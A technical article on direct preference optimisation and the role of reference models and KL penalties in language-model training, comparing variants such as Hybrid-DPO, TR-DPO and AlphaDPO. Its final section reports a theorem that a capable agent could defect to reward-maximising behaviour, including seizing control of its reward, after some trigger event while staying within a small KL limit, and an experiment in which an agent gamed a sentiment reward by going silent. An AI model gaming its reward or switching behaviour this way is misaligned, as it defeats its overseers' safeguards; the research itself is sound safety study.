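In the example, the first term on the right is −10. With a β of 0.1, the preference of 60% of judges for the chosen response adds 4.1 nats, so the ideal policy still favours the rejected response by 5.9 nats. If 80% of judges prefer the chosen response, that adds 13.9 nats and reverses the ranking. A KL penalty should behave this way, because weak evidence shouldn't overturn a strong prior.

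Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate the ranking accuracy of an ideal policy on AlpacaFarm, where four people had voted on each pair. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model built on Mistral, an ideal policy would reach between 90% and 100%, depending on β, but the model itself reached 42%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, reached 40%, compared with 91% to 100% for an ideal policy.

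The gap overstates the failure of DPO. Zephyr's preference training used UltraFeedback, not these pairs, so part of the gap is ordinary failure to generalise. The limits for whole responses also look too high. With a β of 1, the formula adds at most about 7 nats, even for a unanimous vote. Zephyr's median limit, which corresponds to that β, is 99%, but its SFT model ranked only 41.5% of the pairs correctly. For the 99% limit to be right, nearly all the SFT model's errors would have to be smaller than 7 nats, and a length difference of ten tokens can easily produce a larger error.

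### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by following 1,000 training pairs as they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds each. They sorted the pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the policy now did.

In the Pythia run they present in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The training loss fell steadily, mostly because the margin grew on pairs the policy already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the policy had begun to overfit.

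To rank a pair correctly, the policy has to move further than the reference model's error. If the reference favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, this happens exactly when the DPO loss for the pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below:

| Reference model's error $c$ (nats) | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.47 |
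| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.31 |

At a β of 0.1, correcting an error of 50 nats requires the pair's loss to fall to a level that few pairs reach in ordinary training, and by then the pair has almost no weight in the gradient. Chen and colleagues observed that pairs with large errors were much longer than the easy ones and had less clear labels.

IPO can stop even sooner. With τ = 0.1, a perfectly trained IPO policy would still favour the rejected response in the example by 5 nats.

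### Better ranking, worse answers

The table of required losses suggests that a smaller β should correct more rankings, and the β sweep by Liu and colleagues supports this. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they measured how often the implicit reward ranked the preferred response first and how often the policy's own probabilities did.

| β | Mistral-7B, implicit reward | Mistral-7B, policy | Tulu-2-7B, implicit reward | Tulu-2-7B, policy |
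|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With β at 0.1, the implicit reward ranked nearly three quarters of the pairs correctly, but the Mistral policy ranked only about half correctly. A smaller β closed most of this gap and hardly changed the implicit reward's accuracy.

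However, better ranking did not lead to better answers. Both policies ranked responses best at a β of 0.005, but at that setting Tulu's output degenerated and Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score fell.

Chen and colleagues found the same divergence between ranking accuracy and win rate within a single training run of Pythia-2.8B. Both rose at first, but once the weights had moved far enough from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

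They also trained policies with versions of DPO that multiply the reference model's part of the margin by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only at factors of 1.25 or more. They suggest that widening margins far from the reference model damages the writing ability the policy acquired in pretraining.

### Premature satisfaction

Now suppose that training has moved the policy part of the way in the example:

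| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Policy log-probability | −55 | −52 | −3 |
| Change | +5 | −2 | +7 |

With a β of 0.1, the margin is 0.7 and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−0.7), or about 0.33, even though the policy still gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. Without the reference model in the loss, the margin would be −0.3 and the weight about 0.57.

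DPO reduces the weight on a pair as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They found that a Llama-3-8B reference model favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs, even after training with SimPO. Weaker reference models did so more often.

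The strength of the effect depends on β. At a β of 0.01, the two weights in the example would be nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.51. Premature satisfaction then matters only for errors of around 100 nats, which long responses can produce.

### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees with the label

The remedy of Yuan and colleagues changes one term. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference for the reference model. DPO uses $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, and the new loss is

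$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)\Big).$$

The loss changes only when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. It then sets $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to 0, as if both responses were equally likely under the reference model. In the example, this raises $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from −10 to 0 and the weight from 0.33 to 0.57.

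Yuan and colleagues call the method HyPO, short for Hybrid-DPO. Song and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method, which samples text from the policy and penalises its reverse KL. Hybrid-DPO neither generates text nor measures KL divergence, and its training time was within about 1% of DPO's.

The change also shifts the training optimum. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the first response and the dataset contains both labels in that proportion. At DPO's optimum, the first response's log-probability is 5.9 nats below the second's, whereas at Hybrid-DPO's optimum the two are almost equal. Hybrid-DPO therefore no longer solves the KL-penalised objective from which DPO is derived.

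Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B SFT model with each loss, using a β of 0.01 and identical settings. They also tested DPO with an added likelihood term on the preferred response, after trying five weights for that term.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
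| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Hybrid-DPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. This is good evidence that the change helps, although it comes from one model and one dataset.

The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a method that combines this change with a reference model already trained with SimPO and a required additional lead of 10 nats on every pair. On the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the change to the reference term alone accounted for 4.7 of them. Yuan and colleagues didn't test ordinary DPO with the same reference model and the extra lead, so the full comparison doesn't show how much that change adds to the other two.

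The Hybrid-DPO paper also says that the method maintains or improves performance on every other task tested, but this is not true of mathematics. On GSM8K, Hybrid-DPO scored 49.7 against DPO's 54.7 when training started from Llama-3-8B-Base, and 70.3 against 73.5 when it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Another risk is that the reference model is right and the label is wrong. At the start of training, with a β of 0.1, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Hybrid-DPO gives a weight of 0.73 to a pair where the reference model disagrees with the label by 10 nats, and 0.99 where it disagrees by 50. Mislabelled pairs may therefore have more influence than they do in DPO, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

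### Length in the log-ratio

Subtracting the reference log-probability removes most of the direct effect of length, but the log-ratio is still a sum over tokens, so a general shift in the policy changes it more for a longer response. If the policy's log-probability rises by 0.02 nats on every token, the log-ratio rises by 6 nats for a preferred response of 300 tokens and by 2 nats for a rejected one of 100 tokens. With a β of 0.1, the margin then rises by 0.4 only because the preferred response is longer.

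The bias reverses if every token loses 0.02 nats, which is closer to what happens when preferred responses become less likely. The longer preferred response then loses more in total, so the margin falls by 0.4 and training has to make up the difference. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens, as the Tülu 3 recipe does, cancels a uniform shift in either direction.

We can tell from the outputs that length matters, but not exactly how. Policies trained with a small β give longer answers, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a learned preference for length, but the policies could learn that preference from the labels even if the loss were neutral about length.

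Hybrid-DPO may strengthen the effect, because long preferred responses often have a lower total log-probability than the rejected ones and so receive extra weight. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full method raised the raw win rate from DPO's 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-controlled rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. This suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer answers.

### Responses from other models

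Stored preference data often come from models other than the reference model, and teacher models frequently write or filter the data, as Sun (2026) points out in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*.

When another model wrote the responses, the reference model's log-probabilities reflect how familiar the style is as well as how good the answers are. DPO subtracts these from the policy's log-probabilities, which cancels the effect of familiarity at the start of training, when the two models are identical. But if one teacher model wrote most of the preferred responses, the policy can widen many margins during training by adopting that teacher's phrasing and layout, whether or not its answers improve. None of the experiments above varies who wrote the responses while keeping their quality the same, so the size of this problem is unknown.

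Pairs from other models also say little about the text that the reference model itself would write. Sun adds this text to training. For each prompt, the reference model generates one greedy response, choosing the most likely token at every step, and the responses are stored in advance. Training then penalises the policy for giving this response a high probability, but only while the policy ranks the stored pair wrongly. With the settings that worked best for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss for a pair is

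$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 2w\log\big(1+e^{1+a}\big),$$

where $a$ is the policy's average log-probability per token for the greedy response. The weight $w$ is the rejected response's lead over the preferred one in nats, or zero if the preferred response leads.

In the example, $w$ is 3. If the greedy response has 100 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.3, the penalty pushes down its total log-probability with a gradient of about 0.040, compared with DPO's gradient of 0.033 on each stored response. For a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 50 nats, the penalty's gradient would be 0.67, while DPO's cannot exceed β, which is 0.1 here. The penalty can therefore dominate training on the pairs with the largest errors.

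The method, which Sun calls DPOP, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 41.84% to 46.35% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 66.90% to 78.22% on Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO scored 44.01% on Llama and 73.08% on Gemma. DPOP's answers were 8% longer than DPO's on Llama and 4% longer on Gemma.

These results probably overstate the gain, because they are the best from a search over settings ranked by the same benchmark. The fifth-best Llama setting scored 43.52%, below SimPO. The form of the penalty also matters. A different penalty, applied directly to the probability of each token, scored 41.36%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

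A greedy response may be better than both responses in the stored pair, but no judge compares it with them. Sun leaves open how to tell harmful greedy responses from acceptable ones. The penalty also works against the purpose of a KL constraint, because it lowers the probability of text that the reference model strongly favours.

### Does an anchor need to rank well?

A reference model can be useful even if it ranks responses no better than chance. In the penalised objective, the reward provides the information about which response is better, while the reference model serves to keep probability on sensible text. Ranking accuracy doesn't test this, because both responses in a pair are usually fluent. In the example, the reference model misranks the pair by 10 nats, but it might give a string of 50 random tokens a log-probability of −500, 440 nats below the lower-scored real answer.

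A wrong ranking is also weak evidence of what the policy will write. At log-probabilities of −55 and −52, the policy would almost never produce either response word for word. Training on the pair is useful if it improves the answers the policy does produce, and it can do this without reversing the order of the two stored responses. Chen and colleagues themselves do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In Liu and colleagues' experiment without a reference model, ranking accuracy rose while the answers got worse.

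The defence is limited because the DPO loss uses the reference model's rankings even when they are wrong. These rankings determine which pairs lose weight early, so a useful pair can lose weight because the reference misjudged it on length or unfamiliar style. The controlled test of Hybrid-DPO suggests that this harms training. But Hybrid-DPO still uses the reference model on roughly half the pairs, so its results support correcting the reference's influence but do not show that training would be better without a reference.

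## Does a different or updated reference model help?

Using a stronger reference model, or updating the reference repeatedly during training, can raise a DPO policy's scores. It doesn't necessarily make training safer, because β then limits the policy's distance from the new reference, and the policy can end up much further from its starting model. In theory, combining several reference models constrains the policy more tightly, but in a test with seven references, the combinations nearly always did worse than a single reference.

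### Borrowing a stronger reference

Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference instead of a copy of the starting policy. Both chat models are more capable than the starting policy, scoring 20.55 and 34.40 respectively on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The researchers trained the Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B models from their β sweep with these references, using five values of β from 0.005 to 10. The table gives the best score for each combination.

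| Reference model | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| Copy of the starting model | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Mistral-7B gained 4.0 points with the Mistral reference, which is more than sampling error would explain. With the same reference, Tulu never regained its pre-DPO score, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or lower. With the Llama reference, both models scored within a point of their results using their own copies as references, so those differences could be chance.

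The best β was much larger with a helpful reference. This may be because a borrowed reference affects, from the first step, how much weight each pair gets. Suppose the policy's log-probability for the preferred response is 2 nats below that for the rejected one, while the new reference puts it 4 nats above. When β is 1, the margin starts at −6 and the pair has a weight of 0.998. If the reference instead puts the preferred response 8 nats below, the margin starts at +6 and the weight is 0.002. When β is 0.01, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. A large β therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the reference ranks better than the policy does, which helps only if the reference's rankings are informative.

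Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model being trained, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-7B did best with a Mistral reference, and Tulu, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama reference. Tulu and its Llama reference used different tokenizers, but DPO can still compare them because it needs only the total log-probability each model assigns to a text.

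Results from two starting models and two references only weakly support this hypothesis. Tulu's gain from the Llama reference was only 0.7 points. The references also differed in size, strength and writing style, any of which could explain the pattern. Llama-3-70B has ten times as many parameters as Tulu, so their similarity is debatable. A better test would use many more combinations and measure similarity independently of the results. The paper considers KL divergence as a measure of similarity but warns that the estimates would have high variance.

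The borrowed reference improved the scores for Mistral-7B, although the trained policy still scored slightly below the reference. The borrowed reference's effect on the safeguard is unknown. Staying close to a carefully trained chat model might be safer than staying close to one's own SFT model, but AlpacaEval 2 doesn't test this.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, replaced the frozen reference with recent versions of the policy. They called the method trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) and tried two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way after every step:

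$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

With an α of 0.6, the original weights make up about 1% of the reference after five steps. The reference is then almost a copy of the policy from a step or two earlier.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends TR-DPO as a remedy for a "stale" reference, on the grounds that the KL penalty grows until it dominates the loss. The DPO loss contains no such penalty, but pairs do lose weight as their margins grow. A hard update resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. Soft updates keep every margin close to zero, so all pairs have a weight of about 0.5 throughout training. β then has little effect beyond setting the size of the gradient updates.

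Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that these resets can counteract the fall in the probability of preferred responses. The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, which they suggest makes a fall that has already begun hard to reverse. They tested the resets on the small synthetic task from Rafailov and colleagues' overoptimisation study, with 100 random seeds. DPO again moved probability to sequences absent from the data, whereas TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the preferred one more likely.

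The next table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Soft updates use an α of 0.8, and hard updates happen every 32 steps.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
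| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

Soft updates raised DPO's Arena-Hard score from 15.9 to 21.3 for the first model and from 32.6 to 34.7 for the second. The fixed-reference scores came from the SimPO paper, which did not try the smaller β values that worked best for DPO in later tuning. Better tuning might therefore have achieved part of this gain with a fixed reference.

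Earlier experiments with Pythia models gave mixed results. GPT-4 compared answers from TR-DPO and DPO on 500 test prompts for each of two tasks and three model sizes. Counting soft and hard updates separately, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the 12 comparisons. The 8.4% improvement cited in the paper's introduction is the difference between wins (49.4%) and losses (41.0%) for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries with hard updates. With soft updates, the same model lost 47.8% of comparisons with DPO and won 40.0%.

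### A KL limit with a moving anchor

Suppose that training reaches the optimum for a reward $r$, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and training begins again with the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $n$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A single round with coefficient $\beta/n$ would give the same policy as $n$ updates at $\beta$. For example, ten updates at $\beta = 1$ constrain the policy no more than one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

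The two-response example from the first section shows how the distance builds up. The original model gives the rare response a probability of 0.1, the rare response has a reward 1 higher than the common response's, and β is 1.

| Rounds | Probability of the rare response | Reverse KL from the latest reference (nats) | Reverse KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
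| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 2.30 |

Each round moves the policy at most 0.12 nats from its current reference, but the policy ends 2.30 nats from the original model. Adding up the KL from each round would underestimate the total, since the first three rounds sum to 0.31 nats when the policy is already 1.00 nats from the original model. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the KL of one step.

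Updating the reference model also removes IPO's fixed limit on the log-probability gap between two responses. With a τ of 0.1, IPO's target is a gap 5 nats wider than the reference's. If training reaches that target before each of ten updates, the gap can widen by 50 nats in total.

Changing the reference even once can make β misleading. Liu and colleagues took the Mistral policy they had trained at a β of 0.01 and used it as the reference for training the original SFT model again. The best β was now 1, which is 100 times larger, but the new reference had already moved away from the original, so the ideal policy is the one that a β of about 0.0099 would give with the original reference. The score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75, which is within sampling error.

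Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL from the original SFT model, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Anthropic's dialogue data and several values of β. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO had similar ratings. As KL grew, DPO's ratings began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not produce the same result.

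TR-DPO therefore did better at a given distance from the original model, and its best policies also moved further away. This trades the safeguard for higher scores. The ratings suggest that the extra distance didn't harm the qualities GPT-4 judged, but 150 prompts are too few to rule out rarer problems. Anyone who relies on KL as a limit would have to keep the original model and measure the distance from it separately, because the training loss no longer includes that distance.

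### AlphaDPO's adaptive reference

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, instead define the reference by a formula that includes the policy:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \propto U(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $U$ is a uniform distribution, and an α of zero gives SimPO. To see what the formula does, write $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, as in the previous section, for the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under each model. Leaving out length normalisation, the expression inside σ becomes

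$$\beta\big[(1-\alpha)\Delta_\theta + \alpha\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big] - \gamma.$$

DPO subtracts $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, whereas AlphaDPO adds a fraction of it. AlphaDPO therefore gives extra weight to pairs that the reference misranks, as does the method of Yuan and colleagues. The AlphaDPO paper describes an α of 1 as equivalent to DPO, but at that value the policy's own ranking drops out of the expression.

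In practice, AlphaDPO standardises the adjustment across the training data and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so it acts as a separate target for each pair. The more the policy has already separated the two responses relative to the reference, the larger the lead the loss requires, whereas DPO gives such pairs less weight. AlphaDPO therefore adds no pull back towards the reference.

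The improvement over SimPO was consistent but small:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better-ranked data | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

AlphaDPO's average gain over SimPO in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score is 2.25 points, although the text of the paper gives it as 3. AlphaDPO also has an extra coefficient to tune, and the best value differed between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

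The evidence that AlphaDPO controls KL is weaker. Wu and colleagues base this claim on an argument that their adjustment approximates the token-level KL term in TDPO. The approximation replaces an average over all possible next tokens with the log-ratio of the one token in the data. A KL divergence can't be negative, but this substitute is negative whenever a response has become more likely. If the approximation were exact, the KL term would also cancel the whole reward margin in TDPO, and training would have no effect.

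AlphaDPO's measured KL was about the same as SimPO's or slightly lower. The measurement used the stored preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't cover text that only the trained policy would write. AlphaDPO improved the scores somewhat, and nothing suggests that it let the policy drift further than SimPO did, which already depended on a short run at a low learning rate to limit drift.

### Several references at once

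With several reference models, the natural extension of the RLHF objective is to penalise a weighted average of the divergences:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that this is the same as using one combined reference. Since the weights add up to one, the weighted log-ratios merge into a single one, which gives

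$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi) - \log C, \qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{C}\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k},$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the DPO loss. The reference log-probability of a response is then simply the weighted average of the models' log-probabilities.

With this formula, a single model that gives a response a very low probability can sharply lower the combined probability. Suppose one model gives a response a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.000001, and the weights are equal. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.25, but the formula gives about 0.0007 before the division by $C$. The policy can therefore incur a large penalty for a response that only one model rates as very unlikely, which could strengthen the safeguard. However, the references may also differ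 on good answers. If one of two equally weighted models gives a pair of answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the combined reference gives each answer 0.5, and no policy can bring the weighted penalty below 0.51 nats.

Le and colleagues had earlier proposed multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), which uses an approximation to this objective, and a simpler method that averages the DPO losses for each reference. They weight the references for each training pair in proportion to $|\log\pi_k(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_k(y_l\mid x)|$. Because of the absolute value, a reference that prefers the wrong response gets as much weight as one that prefers the right response equally strongly.

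*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, December 2025) tested four alternatives. Two set fixed weights from held-out pairs, one using each reference's confidence and the other its ranking accuracy. The third used each reference's confidence on the previous batch. The fourth chose one reference per batch, favouring references whose use had been followed by higher validation accuracy.

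One paper trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On SafeRLHF, all four alternatives ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the original weighting, but ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, the only combination that beat the single references averaged the DPO losses with weights based on accuracy, and the error bars were wide. This result contradicts the paper's statement elsewhere that accuracy weighting failed to train on UltraFeedback.

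Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven references, was the exception. It was often confident and wrong, so the confidence-based methods gave it most of the weight. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little and that the reference mainly serves to keep the text grammatical. Their experiment can't show that it keeps text grammatical, because they measured only how well the policies ranked stored pairs. Liu and colleagues judged generated answers when they swapped references, and found that a badly chosen reference can break a model. Using multiple references brought no reliable gain in scores in Wu and Echarghaoui's experiment, and their possible value as a safeguard remains untested.

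### Merged references and repeated retraining

Iterative DPO runs in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model ranks them, and training on the new pairs uses the current policy as the reference. The new responses improve coverage, because text that has gained probability can now be ranked low. But the reference changes every round, so if a policy has learned from wrong labels, the next one is regularised towards it.

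Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a reward model to rank the responses and reversed 10% of the labels. Ordinary iterative DPO performed best after the second round and worse after the third.

Their remedy is to build each new reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far, including the starting model:

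$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}.$$

They train the coefficients $a_t$ to separate preferred from rejected responses, with an entropy bonus that discourages putting all the weight on one model. Without the bonus, one model received nearly all the weight, and the final policy beat the SFT model in 63.0% of comparisons. This win rate rose to 68.4% with a moderate bonus, but was 64.8% with a larger one, which made the coefficients almost equal.

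Averaging should also slow the drift. The following estimates assume that averaging weights has about the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, which is reasonable when the models differ little, and that every round reaches its optimum for the same reward. Three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO at a β of 0.1 move the model as far as a single round at 0.033, or at 0.055 with equal averaging. After ten rounds, the equivalent β is 0.010 without averaging and 0.034 with it. The distance still has no fixed limit with averaging, but it grows much more slowly.

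Learning the coefficients may weaken this protection. The models that best fit the preference labels, including the reversed ones, get more weight, but the starting model is useful as an anchor because it has not trained on those labels. Only the entropy bonus ensures that the starting model keeps some weight in the merge. The win rates show that merging can improve the answers, but showing that it also improves the protection would require comparing each round's KL from the starting model.

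## Does a small KL divergence guarantee acceptable behaviour?

A policy can have a small KL divergence from its reference model and still sometimes behave unacceptably. KL is an average over the policy's responses, so a huge change in the probability of a rare response may add little to it. It also measures distance from the reference model rather than from good behaviour, and a model trained to imitate people assigns some probability to things those people would never do. A KL limit still works well against incoherent text and keeps behaviour infrequent if it is extremely unlikely under the reference model.

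### One bad response in a hundred

Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful response a log-probability of −50. The policy gives it a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% among the remaining responses in the reference model's proportions. The reverse KL is then

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-50}} + 0.99\log 0.99 \approx 0.454 - 0.010 = 0.444\ \text{nats}.$$

The harmful response is now about $e^{45}$ times more likely than it was. The reference model would practically never write it, but the policy writes it once in every hundred answers to this prompt. Yet the KL is only about a hundredth of the 45 nats that Song and colleagues measured for their smaller DPO policy.

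Errors in the reference model's probabilities are just as hard to detect. If a better reference model gave the harmful response a log-probability of −70, the KL from that model would be 0.644 nats. The KL changes by only 0.2 nats, even though the original reference probability is wrong by a factor of about 500 million.

Reported KL values usually average over prompts as well. If the policy behaves this way on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference model on the rest, the average KL is 0.0004 nats.

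Song and colleagues give a general formula for how much likelier a response can become. At a given KL, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ can be as large as $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\pi(y\mid x))$. This is only approximate, since in the example it gives $e^{44.4}$ and the true ratio is $e^{45.4}$. A strict bound adds 1 to the exponent:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\pi(y\mid x)}+1\Big).$$

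The extra 1 accounts for responses that became less likely, which add negative terms to the KL. With a KL of 10 nats, a response that the policy always gives can be at most about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model, but one that it gives 1% of the time can be about $e^{1000}$ times more likely.

### When the reference model is an imitation

Developers would like a policy to stay close to people they trust, but they can only compare it with a model trained to imitate those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while the imitation and an identical policy take it 1% of the time. The policy's KL from the imitation is zero, but its KL from the people is infinite. Training the imitation does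 little to prevent this, because it minimises the KL of the people from the imitation, which is only 0.01 nats here.

Their main theorem applies this to an ideal imitator. It predicts what people will do by weighing every computer program that could have produced their behaviour so far, a method called Solomonoff induction. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. The proof works as follows:

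1. Take any program that has predicted the people's behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to switch, once some event E has happened, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. If E has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions, so the data cannot favour one over the other.
4. The imitator therefore always keeps some probability on the switch. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for E and then switch, and the length of the added instruction limits its KL from the imitator.

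Each extra bit raises the agent's KL divergence by at most 0.69 nats, so a 100-bit instruction would add at most 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. The increase is small when both E and the reward are simple to describe. It doesn't depend on how the people would have behaved after E, or on how long the agent acts afterwards.

More training data hardly helps, because it can rule out only switches in behaviour tied to events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

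The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest KL limit, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, which the paper argues is plausible for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward. No one can run Solomonoff induction, so experiments are needed to show whether the result is relevant to language models.

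Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, generated the student's replies and also served as the reference model. The agent's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers found a fixed KL penalty hard to tune, so they built the policy network so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set limit.

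With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the agent's first few turns, because once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it to move towards the same behaviour, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the reference model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

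A KL of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, although they could not measure this. They also found that, with the same total KL budget, longer conversations contained silent turns at least as often as shorter ones, even though the KL per token was lower. A low KL per token therefore does not show that behaviour is acceptable when responses are long.

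This is a mild failure under a crude reward, and the agent was too weak to test the theorem's more worrying predictions. But the experiment confirms that an agent can use a small KL budget to push a language model into a simple pattern, and that staying there adds little KL divergence.

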